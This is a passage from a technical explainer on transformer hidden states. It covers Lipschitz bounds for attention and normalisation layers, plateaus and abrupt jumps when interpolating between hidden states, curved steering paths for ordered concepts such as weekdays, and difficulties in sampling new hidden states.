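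A model can also produce a usable sentence embedding without fine-tuning. The prompt asks it to sum up the sentence in one word, and the embedding is the last hidden state before it answers. But this prompt makes summarising the sentence the next-token task. If the prompt ended with a different question about the same sentence, the last hidden state would serve a different prediction.

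## How smooth is the map from a hidden state to the output?

If someone moves one hidden state slightly and runs the remaining layers, the next-token probabilities change continuously, and most transformers have a finite limit on how steeply they can change. However, the limits researchers can prove for capable models are so high that they rule out almost nothing. The generated text can only change in discrete steps, because the software has to choose one token or another.

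### Continuity, slope and useful limits

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number K such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. The smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant. For a function of one number, this is the steepest slope of its graph. For a function of many numbers, the slope at a point is the largest factor by which the function stretches a very small step in any direction. It equals the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives.

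People who call a network "smooth" may mean that it is continuous, that its slope is bounded, or that the bound is low enough to be useful. The exponential function is continuous, but its slope grows without bound. The ideal VAE decoder from the two-point example with σ = 0.1 has a bounded slope, but it is still nearly a step function.

Every operation in a standard transformer, from the embeddings to the probabilities, is continuous, so the whole map is continuous. Whether its slope is bounded depends mainly on attention and normalisation.

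### Why attention alone has no limit

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token's state is a single number. The output at position i is then

f_i = Σ P_ij x_j, with P_ij proportional to exp(a · x_i · x_j)

where a is a learned weight and the sum runs over all N tokens. If x_i = 0, all the scores are zero, so every token gets the weight 1/N and the output is the plain average. The derivative at that point is

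∂f_i/∂x_i = a · Var(x) + 1/N

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. Nothing limits this variance if the tokens can lie arbitrarily far apart.

With a = 1 and three tokens at 0, s and −s, the slope for the first token is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10, and 6,667 when s = 100. In the last case, moving the first token from 0 to just 0.05 shifts nearly all the attention to the token at 100, and the output goes from 0 to about 99. The slope grows with the square of the distance between tokens because spreading them out makes the scores respond more strongly to x_i and also makes the output move further when the weights change.

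The unlimited growth comes from the products of states that enter the softmax and from the values that it mixes, not from the softmax itself. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proved that the softmax's Lipschitz constant is exactly ½, whereas much earlier work had assumed 1. The slope approaches ½ when two weights are each close to one half and the others are close to zero. Experiments on attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B confirmed that the bound is tight in practice.

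Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention that does have a limit. It replaces the product of query and key with their squared distance:

P_ij proportional to exp(−‖q_i − k_j‖² / √d)

where d is the length of a key. A token at distance r adds about r² to the variance, but its weight falls roughly as exp(−r²), so its total contribution stays limited. Queries and keys must come from the same matrix. Each token is then at distance zero from itself and always keeps some weight on its own position. Without this restriction, Kim and colleagues show, the slope is again unlimited. Even with it, their bound grows roughly as √N · log N with the number of tokens. The major language models still use dot products.

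### Attention shared between two tokens

A head that divides its attention between two tokens shows how steep the output can be at ordinary distances. Let the tokens have the value vectors v₁ and v₂, and let the query move along a straight line while the keys stay fixed. Each score is the product of the query and a fixed key, so the gap between the two scores changes at a constant rate. Call the gap βt, with t = 0 where the scores are equal. The weight on the second token and the head's output are then

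w(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βt))

output = v₁ + w(t) · (v₂ − v₁)

The slope of w is β · w · (1 − w), which is largest at w = ½, where it equals β/4. At that point, the output moves at β/4 times the distance between the two values. The table shows the effect along a path from t = −½ to t = ½.

| β | Weight on the second token, start to end | Slope at the midpoint, in units of ‖v₂ − v₁‖ | Part of the path where the weight is between 10% and 90% |
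|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% to 62% | 0.25 | all of it |
| 10 | 0.7% to 99.3% | 2.5 | 44% |
| 100 | practically 0% to 100% | 25 | 4.4% |

The factor of ¼ is consistent with Nair's softmax constant of ½ because the ¼ measures how fast one weight changes with the gap, whereas the ½ compares the change in both weights with the change in both scores.

The weight follows the same S-shaped curve as the ideal VAE decoder in the two-point example, with β = 2/σ². The VAE's KL term penalizes a large β, but a language model's loss has no equivalent term, and some tasks require large score gaps. For one token to get 90% of a head's attention when 999 others have equal scores, its score must be 9.1 higher than theirs.

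Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound on the slope at a given input that takes the attention weights into account:

slope ≤ ‖W_V‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ · max m(p) )

Here W_V is the matrix that produces the values, P the matrix of attention weights, X the matrix of states, and A the combined query and key matrices. The factor m(p) is the slope of the softmax for one row of weights, and the maximum is over all rows. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in a row, m(p) is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This bound is ½ for two equal weights, about 0.02 for a split of 99% to 1%, and 0.001 for uniform attention over 1,000 tokens. Attention is therefore most sensitive when a head splits its weight evenly between two tokens, and much less sensitive when it puts nearly all its weight on one token or spreads it over many. The term ‖P‖ remains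 in every case, because a head that copies from one token also passes on any change in that token's value.

In a vision transformer with 196 tokens per image, this bound was lower than earlier ones across all heads and layers. Yudin and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a penalty on the softmax part. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, one version of the penalty raised accuracy under a standard adversarial attack from 13.1% to 18.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8%.

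### What changes when states have a limited size

Attention in a real transformer doesn't receive arbitrarily large vectors, since each layer normalises its input first. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, therefore studied inputs whose vectors all have length R or less, where R depends only on the learned gain and offset of the normalisation layer. For one head of masked attention, the kind that language models use, they proved that the Lipschitz constant on n tokens is at most

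√3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n )

where V is the value matrix. For long prompts this grows as √n. One cause of such growth is easy to picture. If all n positions copy from the same token and that token moves by a distance δ, each output moves by about δ. The n outputs together, treated as one long vector, move by √n · δ. The bound covers this combined movement, so it does not mean that each output becomes √n times as sensitive.

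The bound becomes useless as n goes to infinity, so Castin and colleagues also give one that doesn't depend on n:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3 ‖A‖ R²) · exp(2 ‖A‖ R²)

To obtain the second bound, they treat the tokens as a continuous distribution of points, which they call the mean-field regime. This regime is relevant only for extraordinarily long sequences. They also proved that for unmasked attention the √n growth occurs for some inputs, as long as n is below about exp(2γR²), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. In trained GPT-2 and BERT models, γR² was between about 100 and 1,000, so even the lowest limit is about 10^87 tokens. The exponential in the second bound is at least that large, so the √n bound is far lower for real prompts.

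Castin and colleagues compared these worst cases with real text by measuring the slope of individual attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the slope grew approximately as n^(1/4). On inputs constructed to be difficult, it grew at the full √n rate. If these rates continued, a prompt 100 times as long would have a slope about 3 times as high on ordinary text and 10 times as high in the worst case.

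In trained GPT-2, however, the slope could grow faster than √n, apparently because the vectors entering attention also changed in length as the prompts got longer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds R fixed, but the n^(1/4) rate may not apply to trained language models in general.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the restriction to bounded inputs matters little in practice, because a vocabulary has finitely many tokens and their embeddings cannot be arbitrarily large. That holds for prompts, but a researcher can patch in a vector of any length. Then only the normalisation layers keep the inputs to attention within a known range.

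### Normalisation is steep near zero

Many current models, including Llama 3, use a simple form of normalisation called RMSNorm. For a vector x of d numbers, it computes

norm(x) = γ · x / √( ‖x‖²/d + ε )

where γ now stands for the learned gains, one for each coordinate, and ε is a small positive constant. Leaving the gains aside, the steepest slope at x is

1 / √( ‖x‖²/d + ε )

*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same expression for layer normalisation, with the variance of the coordinates in place of ‖x‖²/d. If a vector of 4,096 numbers has length 64, the slope is about 1. If its length is 0.64 and ε is 0.00001, a common choice, the slope is about 95. Two vectors of that length pointing in opposite directions are 1.28 apart before normalisation and about 122 apart afterwards.

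Without ε, the slope would be unbounded, since arbitrarily short vectors pointing in different directions would all end up on the same large sphere. *ModHiFi* (2025) analyses this case and describes normalisation layers as not globally Lipschitz. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) points out that real implementations always include ε, which removes the problem at zero. The slope is then at most the largest gain divided by √ε, as *ROAD* (2026) also finds. With gains of at most 1 and ε = 0.00001, this bound is about 316. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives a bound √d times as high only because it adds ε to the sum of the squares rather than to their average.

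Hidden states from real text may never come near zero. *ModHiFi* measured the shortest vectors entering each normalisation layer on 100 instruction samples and used the result to justify a bound that holds only away from zero. Points between real states can be shorter than the states themselves, though usually not by much. The midpoint of two perpendicular states of equal length is 71% as long as each state, so the slope there is only 1.4 times as large. The steep region near zero matters mainly for a path between two states that point in nearly opposite directions. Von Strauss found that states get longer with depth, so a disturbance of a given size changes the normalised vector more in early layers.

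Normalisation with a positive ε gives the whole transformer a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed prompt length. The normalisation layers have bounded slope and output vectors of bounded length, and attention and the MLP have bounded slope on such vectors. Llama 3's MLP multiplies two projections of its input, so its slope would be unbounded if the input could be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues' theorem covers attention without a preceding normalisation layer, so it doesn't imply that a complete language model has unbounded slope.

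### Why proven limits become so large

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives the rules for combining Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. When one function follows another, the constant of the combined function is at most the product of their constants. A matrix's constant is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector. The activation function GELU has a constant of about 1.13. For a part that adds its output to the stream, x + f(x), the constant is at most 1 plus the constant of f.

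The 32-layer Llama model has 64 such parts. If each had a constant of 1, the limit for the whole stack would be 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19. If normalisation contributed its worst-case factor of 316 in every part, the limit would be 317^64, or about 10^160.

These figures are upper limits, and the true constant may be far lower. For example, one matrix might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product rule gives a limit of 4 for the pair, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Repeating the pair 32 times raises the calculated limit to about 2 × 10^19, while the true constant remains 1. The product rule gives the true constant only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layers have stretched most.

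### Transformers trained under a limit

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested whether a transformer can perform well with a low proven limit. They removed the normalisation layers and replaced the usual addition with a weighted average,

x ← (N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x)

where N is the number of layers. If a block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, this average does too, so adding layers doesn't raise the limit. They also divided the attention scores by the length of the keys instead of its square root, and scaled GELU down to a maximum slope of 1. After every training step, they adjusted the weight matrices to keep their largest singular values within a chosen limit.

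The method worked well on a small task. A model with about two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text with a Lipschitz bound below 2, reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline's developer may not have tuned it carefully. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. In the table, accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly, and the last column gives the model's largest single activation value on a test batch of 393,000 tokens.

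| Proven Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary baseline) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 had a much worse loss, equivalent to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a bound of 10^264. When Newhouse and colleagues used the modified architecture without limiting the weights, training failed.

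A bound of 10^264 gives no practical information about the model. Two lists of probabilities can never be more than √2 apart, so the bound adds information only for input changes smaller than about 10^−264. The 16-bit numbers in which most models store their states can't represent changes that small. The calculation also starts from the size the activations would reach if every layer enlarged them as much as its weights allow. The observed maximum of 160 is far smaller, which suggests that the model operates far from the worst case.

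The experiment therefore shows only that, with this architecture, training method and way of calculating limits, researchers could not prove a low limit on steepness for a model that matched the baseline. A better calculation might give a much lower limit for the same network, so the result doesn't show that a good language model has to be extremely steep. A high limit also doesn't show where the steep places are, if there are any. To find out how a model behaves between two particular states, one has to run it on points along the path between them. Such measurements show long plateaus, which seem to come largely from the MLP layers.

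Researchers are still looking for attention layers with better guarantees. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes recent designs with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) proves that heads using Sinkhorn normalisation have a bound that does not depend on prompt length. Sinkhorn normalisation repeatedly rescales the attention weights so that the total weight each token gives out and the total it receives are both fixed. This prevents all positions from copying the same token, which produced the factor √n above.

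### From probabilities to text

The final step from probabilities to a token is discontinuous, however gently or steeply the probabilities change. Suppose that after "Thanks for all the" the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.301 and "help" 0.300, and that the software always picks the most probable token. A tiny change in a hidden state can reverse their order and switch the output from "fish" to "help". The chosen word then becomes part of the model's input, so everything after it may also be different.

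Random sampling has the same effect. The software draws a random number and uses the probabilities to convert it into a token. If the random number stays fixed while the hidden state moves, the token either never changes or changes abruptly. This is unavoidable for any decoder that produces text, including a text VAE's, because texts are discrete and a continuous function from a vector space to a discrete set must be constant.

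The probability of a complete text changes continuously with the hidden state, since it is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens. But small changes compound over a long text. If a shift in a hidden state raises the probability of every token in a 100-token passage by 1%, the whole passage becomes about 2.7 times as likely. Image decoders are less affected because they output brightness values, and a small change in each value gives a picture that looks almost the same.

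### VAE decoders have no guarantee either

A VAE's decoder usually consists of matrices or convolutions with simple activation functions between them. Kim and colleagues give the standard bound on the slope of such a network, which is the product of the layers' largest singular values if each activation function has a slope of at most 1. This bound is finite for any trained network, but the VAE's loss doesn't limit how large it can be. In the two-point example, the best decoder would have a slope of 10,000 if training settled on σ = 0.01. Spectral normalisation, which Ghosh and colleagues tried, would limit the slope directly.

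The noise in VAE training discourages steep slopes in the decoder, but only in the regions of latent space sampled during training. A language model trained without noise in its hidden states lacks even this local pressure toward smoothness.

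## What happens halfway between two hidden states?

In most trained transformers, moving in a straight line from one hidden state to another hardly changes the output at first. Somewhere along the path, the output switches quickly and then stays close to the output for the second state, without passing through intermediate meanings. The provable limits on how fast the output can change are far too high to predict this, so researchers had to find it by experiment. For some ordered concepts, such as weekdays and ages, the model does give the intermediate answers in the right order along curved paths.

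### Mixing two hidden states

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", for which the top prediction is "quiet". The other replaced "very" with "in", for which the top prediction is "a".

Let A and B be the hidden states at the last position of the two prompts, after the first layer. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt, patched in a mixture of A and B, and let the remaining layers run. They then measured how far the final hidden state had moved:

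d(α) = ‖F(A + α(B − A)) − F(A)‖

F stands for the remaining layers, and α takes 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1. The curve is a straight line if the output changes in proportion to α, and a flat stretch is called a plateau.

The experiment changes only the last position. That is enough for the two prompts about the house, because the words they share come first and have the same hidden states in both. At α = 1, the model therefore computes exactly what it would compute for the second prompt. With two unrelated prompts, the other positions still hold the first prompt, so even α = 1 gives a hybrid, much like Agarwal's patched prompt about the language of France. Moving from one whole text to another requires changing every position at once, and texts of different lengths don't have matching positions. Models built with a single code per text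 avoid this problem.

Some unevenness in the curve comes from interpolating along a straight line. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the state, which depends almost entirely on the state's direction, and that direction turns at a varying rate along the line. For two perpendicular states of equal length, it turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. But a factor of two is much too small to explain the jumps in trained models.

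### Plateaus and jumps

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Stefan Heimersheim, 2024) describes an early version of the experiment on GPT-2 Small. It rotated real hidden states from near the beginning of the model in random directions, keeping their length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When the starting point was instead a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real states, the probabilities began to change immediately.

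Janiak and colleagues also found plateaus between pairs of real states. For the prompts about the house, the curve in Qwen2-0.5B is flat near both ends and jumps sharply in between. The difference between the scores of the top two predictions follows a similar curve, so the jump corresponds to a change in what the model predicts. The curve resembles that of the ideal VAE decoder in the two-point example when the noise is small, where nearly every point on the path gives one of the two original outputs.

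Pairs with similar meanings behaved differently from dissimilar pairs. When the two prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to α. Janiak and colleagues conclude that such states probably lie in the same stable region, an area of the residual stream where the output changes little. Each curve is divided by its own total change, so even a small change in output can produce a straight curve. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. The researchers suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

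They then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The median curve was sharper in larger models, and it sharpened during training. In untrained models it was close to a straight line, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the plateaus. Sharper curves could mean that the model has more regions or narrower boundaries between them. To see which, the researchers mapped a plane through three real states in OLMo-7B at several stages of training. At the start, the output changed gradually across the plane. By the end, the plane contained distinct regions of nearly constant output with narrow boundaries, and in some maps an existing region seemed to split in two.

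Patching after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump near the middle. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but reported Gemma as an exception. A later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B too, though it rotated states at constant length instead of mixing them along a straight line. The exception may therefore have depended on the test or on the version of Gemma.

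### The role of the MLP layers

Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 traced the plateaus to the MLPs. The experimenters again mixed the last hidden states of two prompts that differed only in their final token. They then replaced each layer's attention output with its average over the whole path, so that it could no longer vary with the mixture. The plateaus remained almost unchanged. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared.

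The MLPs' role was not obvious in advance, because an attention head that divides its attention between two tokens can also switch abruptly from one to the other. Normalisation was not needed for the effect either, since a version of GPT-2 Large without it gave almost identical curves. Each MLP's sensitivity to small changes in its input peaked where the output jumped. The published curves cover only a few example pairs in one older model, but Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also observed in newer models that the effect comes mainly from the MLPs.

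The plateaus build up over multiple layers. In GPT-2 Large, they became flatter and the jump became steeper with every layer between the patch and the measurement. To see how small effects can add up, suppose that each layer moves a mixture slightly towards the nearer of the two original states, so that a mixture a fraction w of the way from one state to the other moves to 3w² − 2w³. A mixture that starts 40% of the way along is at 35% after one layer, then at 28%, 20% and 10%, and at 3% after five. A mixture that starts exactly halfway stays there. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 for one layer and 7.6 for five layers together.

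### Do plateaus correct errors?

Heimersheim ran the GPT-2 experiment to test a theory about how models store concepts. In this theory, a model represents more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular, and each active concept adds a little unwanted signal to others. If the model computes with many concepts at once, these errors would build up unless the layers suppress small signals. A random change to a hidden state alters a great many concepts only slightly, so the layers would remove it, producing a plateau.

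A reader who commented on the report suggested a simpler explanation. A good model has to give similar answers to slightly different inputs, so its output should be insensitive to small changes around any real hidden state, whether or not concepts share dimensions. Stefan Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model ought to be insensitive but not how the layers achieve it. A second result of the report was that hidden states are more sensitive to changes towards other real states than to random changes. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result because the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference.

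Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a more specific prediction. If layers suppress small signals for each concept separately, a change along one concept's direction should leave the plateau sooner than an equally large change divided between two concepts. They built directions for concepts such as gender, sentiment and language from matched prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then turned hidden states towards one direction, or towards a mixture of two, until the output had changed by a set amount. Their model of the response is

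response = F( w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p )

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the change along the two directions, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and F is some function of one number. At p = 2, mixtures have the same effect as single directions, once each direction has been scaled by its own sensitivity. Above 2, mixtures have less effect.

The mean p was 2.42 for the concept directions in Gemma-2-9B and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control directions. The concept directions also had values above 2 in five other models, but the effect is small. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, a value of 2.42 means that an even mixture leaves the plateau only about 6% further out than a single direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the true value to be higher, because their directions only approximate the concepts that the model uses. They also accept that plateaus may have another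 cause, such as general robustness learned in training, or layers that move unusual states back towards the activation manifold, the region where the hidden states of real inputs lie.

### Crossing from one region to another

Finlayson and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved between pairs of hidden states along circles around the origin, which keeps the length of the state constant, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed with the angle. Between two real hidden states, this speed rose to a peak, which they call a barrier. Between two artificial states with the same mean and covariance as real ones, there was usually no barrier. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair in 94% to more than 99% of cases, depending on the model.

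They also followed paths between languages. They averaged the layer-16 states of Llama 3.1 8B on English Wikipedia text and on Chinese text, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. Along this direction, the English and Chinese states lay in separate regions where the layers' output changed slowly. In the examples they plotted, the most probable next token was usually English throughout the first region and Chinese throughout the second. The most probable token can only switch abruptly, so how fast the layers' output changes is better evidence for a boundary.

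Activation steering, which adds a vector to hidden states to change a model's behaviour, may therefore work by pushing states across such boundaries. To test this, Finlayson and colleagues chose the strength of the push separately for each state, so that the state landed where the output changed most slowly within the Chinese region. On English web text, the model produced a Chinese character next in 77.9% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength and 58.6% for the plain difference between the averages. The gain over the best fixed strength is modest, but the method required no tuning for Chinese output.

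In another case, moving a single state changed a whole answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct normally answers the question "Why is the sky blue?" When Finlayson and colleagues moved only the first state of its response into the region where the states of refusals lie, the model refused, and the states of later tokens mostly lay in that region without further intervention.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

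Some concepts have an obvious order, so one can say in advance what should lie between two values. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used four such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model, for example, what day comes four days after Monday, what month comes some months after January, which letter comes one or two places after another, or how old Bob is if he is some years older than Alice.

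For each possible answer, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the last position after layer 28 of 32. This gave seven averages for weekdays, 12 for months, 24 for letters and 91 for ages. They kept only the 64 directions in which the states varied most and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages. They fitted a second curve to the model's average next-token probabilities for each answer.

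The researchers then moved from one average state to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the fitted curve, and patched each point into 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight paths, probability jumped between answers that are not neighbours, which they call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the model gave unrelated tokens more total probability than any single answer.

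The shape of the curve explains how this can happen. If the average states for the seven days of the week were perpendicular, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would partly align with those two days and not at all with Tuesday or Wednesday. If they lay on a flat circle, the midpoint would point towards Tuesday and Wednesday but lie so close to the centre that it would hardly favour any day. The midpoint would coincide with the days in between only if the states lay on a straight line.

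To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues computed what they call energy:

energy = Σ −ln( Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ) )

The outer sum runs over the 50 points of the path, and the inner sum runs over the possible answers plus one category for all other tokens. p is the model's output at a point on the path, and q is the closest distribution on the curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs. A point whose output lies on that curve adds zero.

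The table also shows how strongly the distance between two hidden states correlates with the distance between their outputs, measured along the output curve. A correlation of 1 means the two distances are proportional, apart from a constant offset.

| Concept | Energy, straight path | Energy, curved path | Correlation, straight distance | Correlation, distance along curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
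| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

The straight paths had 2.8 times the energy of the curved ones on average, and each of the four differences was at least five times its standard error. For weekdays, even the straight path has a low energy of 0.93. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday adds about 0.35, so the total is equivalent to fewer than three such outputs among the 50. This fits plateaus with a short transition between them. Skipping answers doesn't raise the energy, because an output counts as natural if it is close to any point on the output curve. A path that jumped directly from a normal "Monday" output to a normal "Thursday" output would have an energy of zero.

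The researchers built the curve to pass exactly through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, so one would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" at those points. The experiment is more informative between neighbouring averages, where the output changed gradually.

The comparison with straight paths is also slightly uneven. The researchers replaced the entire hidden state of 4,096 numbers on a straight path, but on a curved path they replaced only its components along the 64 directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own state. This may explain some of the difference in energy, and a straight path confined to the same 64 directions would be a fairer comparison. The correlations of 0.999 for letters and ages are also less impressive than they look, because both curves visit the answers in the same known order, so distances along one tend to grow with distances along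 the other.

### From outputs back to hidden states

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a sequence of natural outputs, such as a gradual change from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for hidden states that would produce it. The search did not use the curve they had fitted to the hidden states, although it stayed within 32 of the same 64 directions. The paths it found bent in much the same way as the curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the curve, they scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight paths scored between 0.23 and 0.42. This is stronger evidence for the curve than the forward test, because many hidden states can produce the same output and the search could have found a path elsewhere.

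The curves can also come from structure in the model's input, not only from facts learned in training. The researchers assigned 25 unrelated nouns to the squares of a five-by-five grid, gave the model a long random walk from square to square, and fitted a curved sheet to the resulting hidden states. Moving along the sheet in one direction changed the predicted position in that direction and left the other coordinate almost unchanged. Moving along a straight path again made the prediction jump between squares. A nine-by-nine grid rolled into a cylinder gave similar correlations. The researchers also trained a small recurrent network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight path between two of the network's internal states, the predicted frame showed a blurred car or one in an ambiguous place. Along the fitted curve, the car moved smoothly uphill.

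In a follow-up study, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to find good paths without sorting the hidden states by answer or specifying in advance whether the curve should close. They trained a small network so that distances in its coordinates match differences between the language model's outputs. On the same four concepts, the network's paths reliably reached the intended answer. By the energy measure, these paths were better than the earlier ones for weekdays and months but worse for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a smooth approximation is useful for choosing paths. They caution against claiming that the model contains a true smooth surface, since each task supplies only a few hundred facts in about 21 wordings each.

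### A curve of beliefs about numbers

Weekdays give only seven answers to check. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a quantity with many more values. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The hidden states for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 formed a smooth but strongly bent curve.

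Halfway between a distribution with a mean of 300 and one with a mean of 700, the ideal result is a mean of 500 with the same standard deviation. The straight path reached a mean of 500, but the spread was much too wide. A path along the curve kept the spread roughly right. Checking only the mean would have missed the straight path's excess spread. For example, an even blend of the two original distributions also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224.

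Because the curve bends, a single direction for "a higher mean" is also of limited use. Sarfati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell hidden states for a mean of 300 from those for 350. Its accuracy fell on pairs of means further along the curve.

The model's own path between two beliefs can also leave the curve. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread widened at first and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. This is reasonable, since the next number is less certain just after a change. So the model also produces wide spreads on its own between two beliefs, and which path counts as natural depends on what one wants to keep constant.

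### Where straight lines still work

A straight line between two nearby points on a curve is a good approximation of the curve between them. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which applies curved paths to the personalities a model can adopt, measures this by dividing the distance along the curve by the straight distance. When the ratio is close to 1, both paths give practically the same result. This may be one reason states for similar prompts can be mixed without an abrupt change.

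Straight mixtures can also work at the start of the model. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) mixed the input embeddings of two words in several Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral models. They report that the models treated some mixtures as meaningful, with properties distinct from those of either word. In a related experiment, they gradually reduced the weight that attention gives to four repetitions of "apple" and asked Llama 3 8B how many fruits the sentence mentions. The most probable answer fell step by step from 4 to 1. These results concern the model's inputs and don't show that mixtures of later hidden states have intermediate meanings.

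Fitting a good curved path between hidden states requires known intermediate points. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the weekdays and had an average state for each, and the answer was always a single word. They leave open whether the method extends to longer outputs or to less clearly defined concepts such as refusal and flattery. Two arbitrary prompts, such as a recipe and a legal contract, have no agreed series of texts between them, so one can't fit a curve between their hidden states or check whether the model followed it.

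## Can one sample a new hidden state?

Next-token training does not specify a distribution for hidden states, so it gives no reason to expect a sensible result from replacing a language model's hidden state with 4,096 random numbers. To sample new hidden states, researchers must first estimate a distribution from real ones. A Gaussian fitted to real states imitates them poorly. A diffusion model trained on one billion hidden states does much better, though it generates states for single positions and not for whole texts.

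### Why a Gaussian has the wrong shape

A language model has no KL term to pull its hidden states towards N(0, I), and samples from that distribution may not even have the right scale. In 4,096 dimensions, these samples have a length of about 64, whereas the typical length of a hidden state varies by layer.

Researchers can correct the scale by drawing from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real states, but the draws can still land far from any real state. The dataset of +1 and −1, for example, has mean 0 and variance 1, so the matching Gaussian is N(0, 1), which is densest halfway between the two data points. About 90% of its draws land more than 0.1 away from both. Ghosh and colleagues had the same problem with a plain autoencoder, whose samples were very poor with one fitted Gaussian and good with a mixture of ten.

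Hidden states seem to have this kind of structure too. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) judge that real states are probably more clustered than samples from a normal distribution. The term "activation manifold" may suggest too tidy a shape. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested statistically whether the region around a token's embedding is fairly flat and smooth, and found violations. They tested input embeddings, so later hidden states could differ, but it is safest to use "activation manifold" to mean just wherever real states lie.

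### Synthetic states in GPT-2

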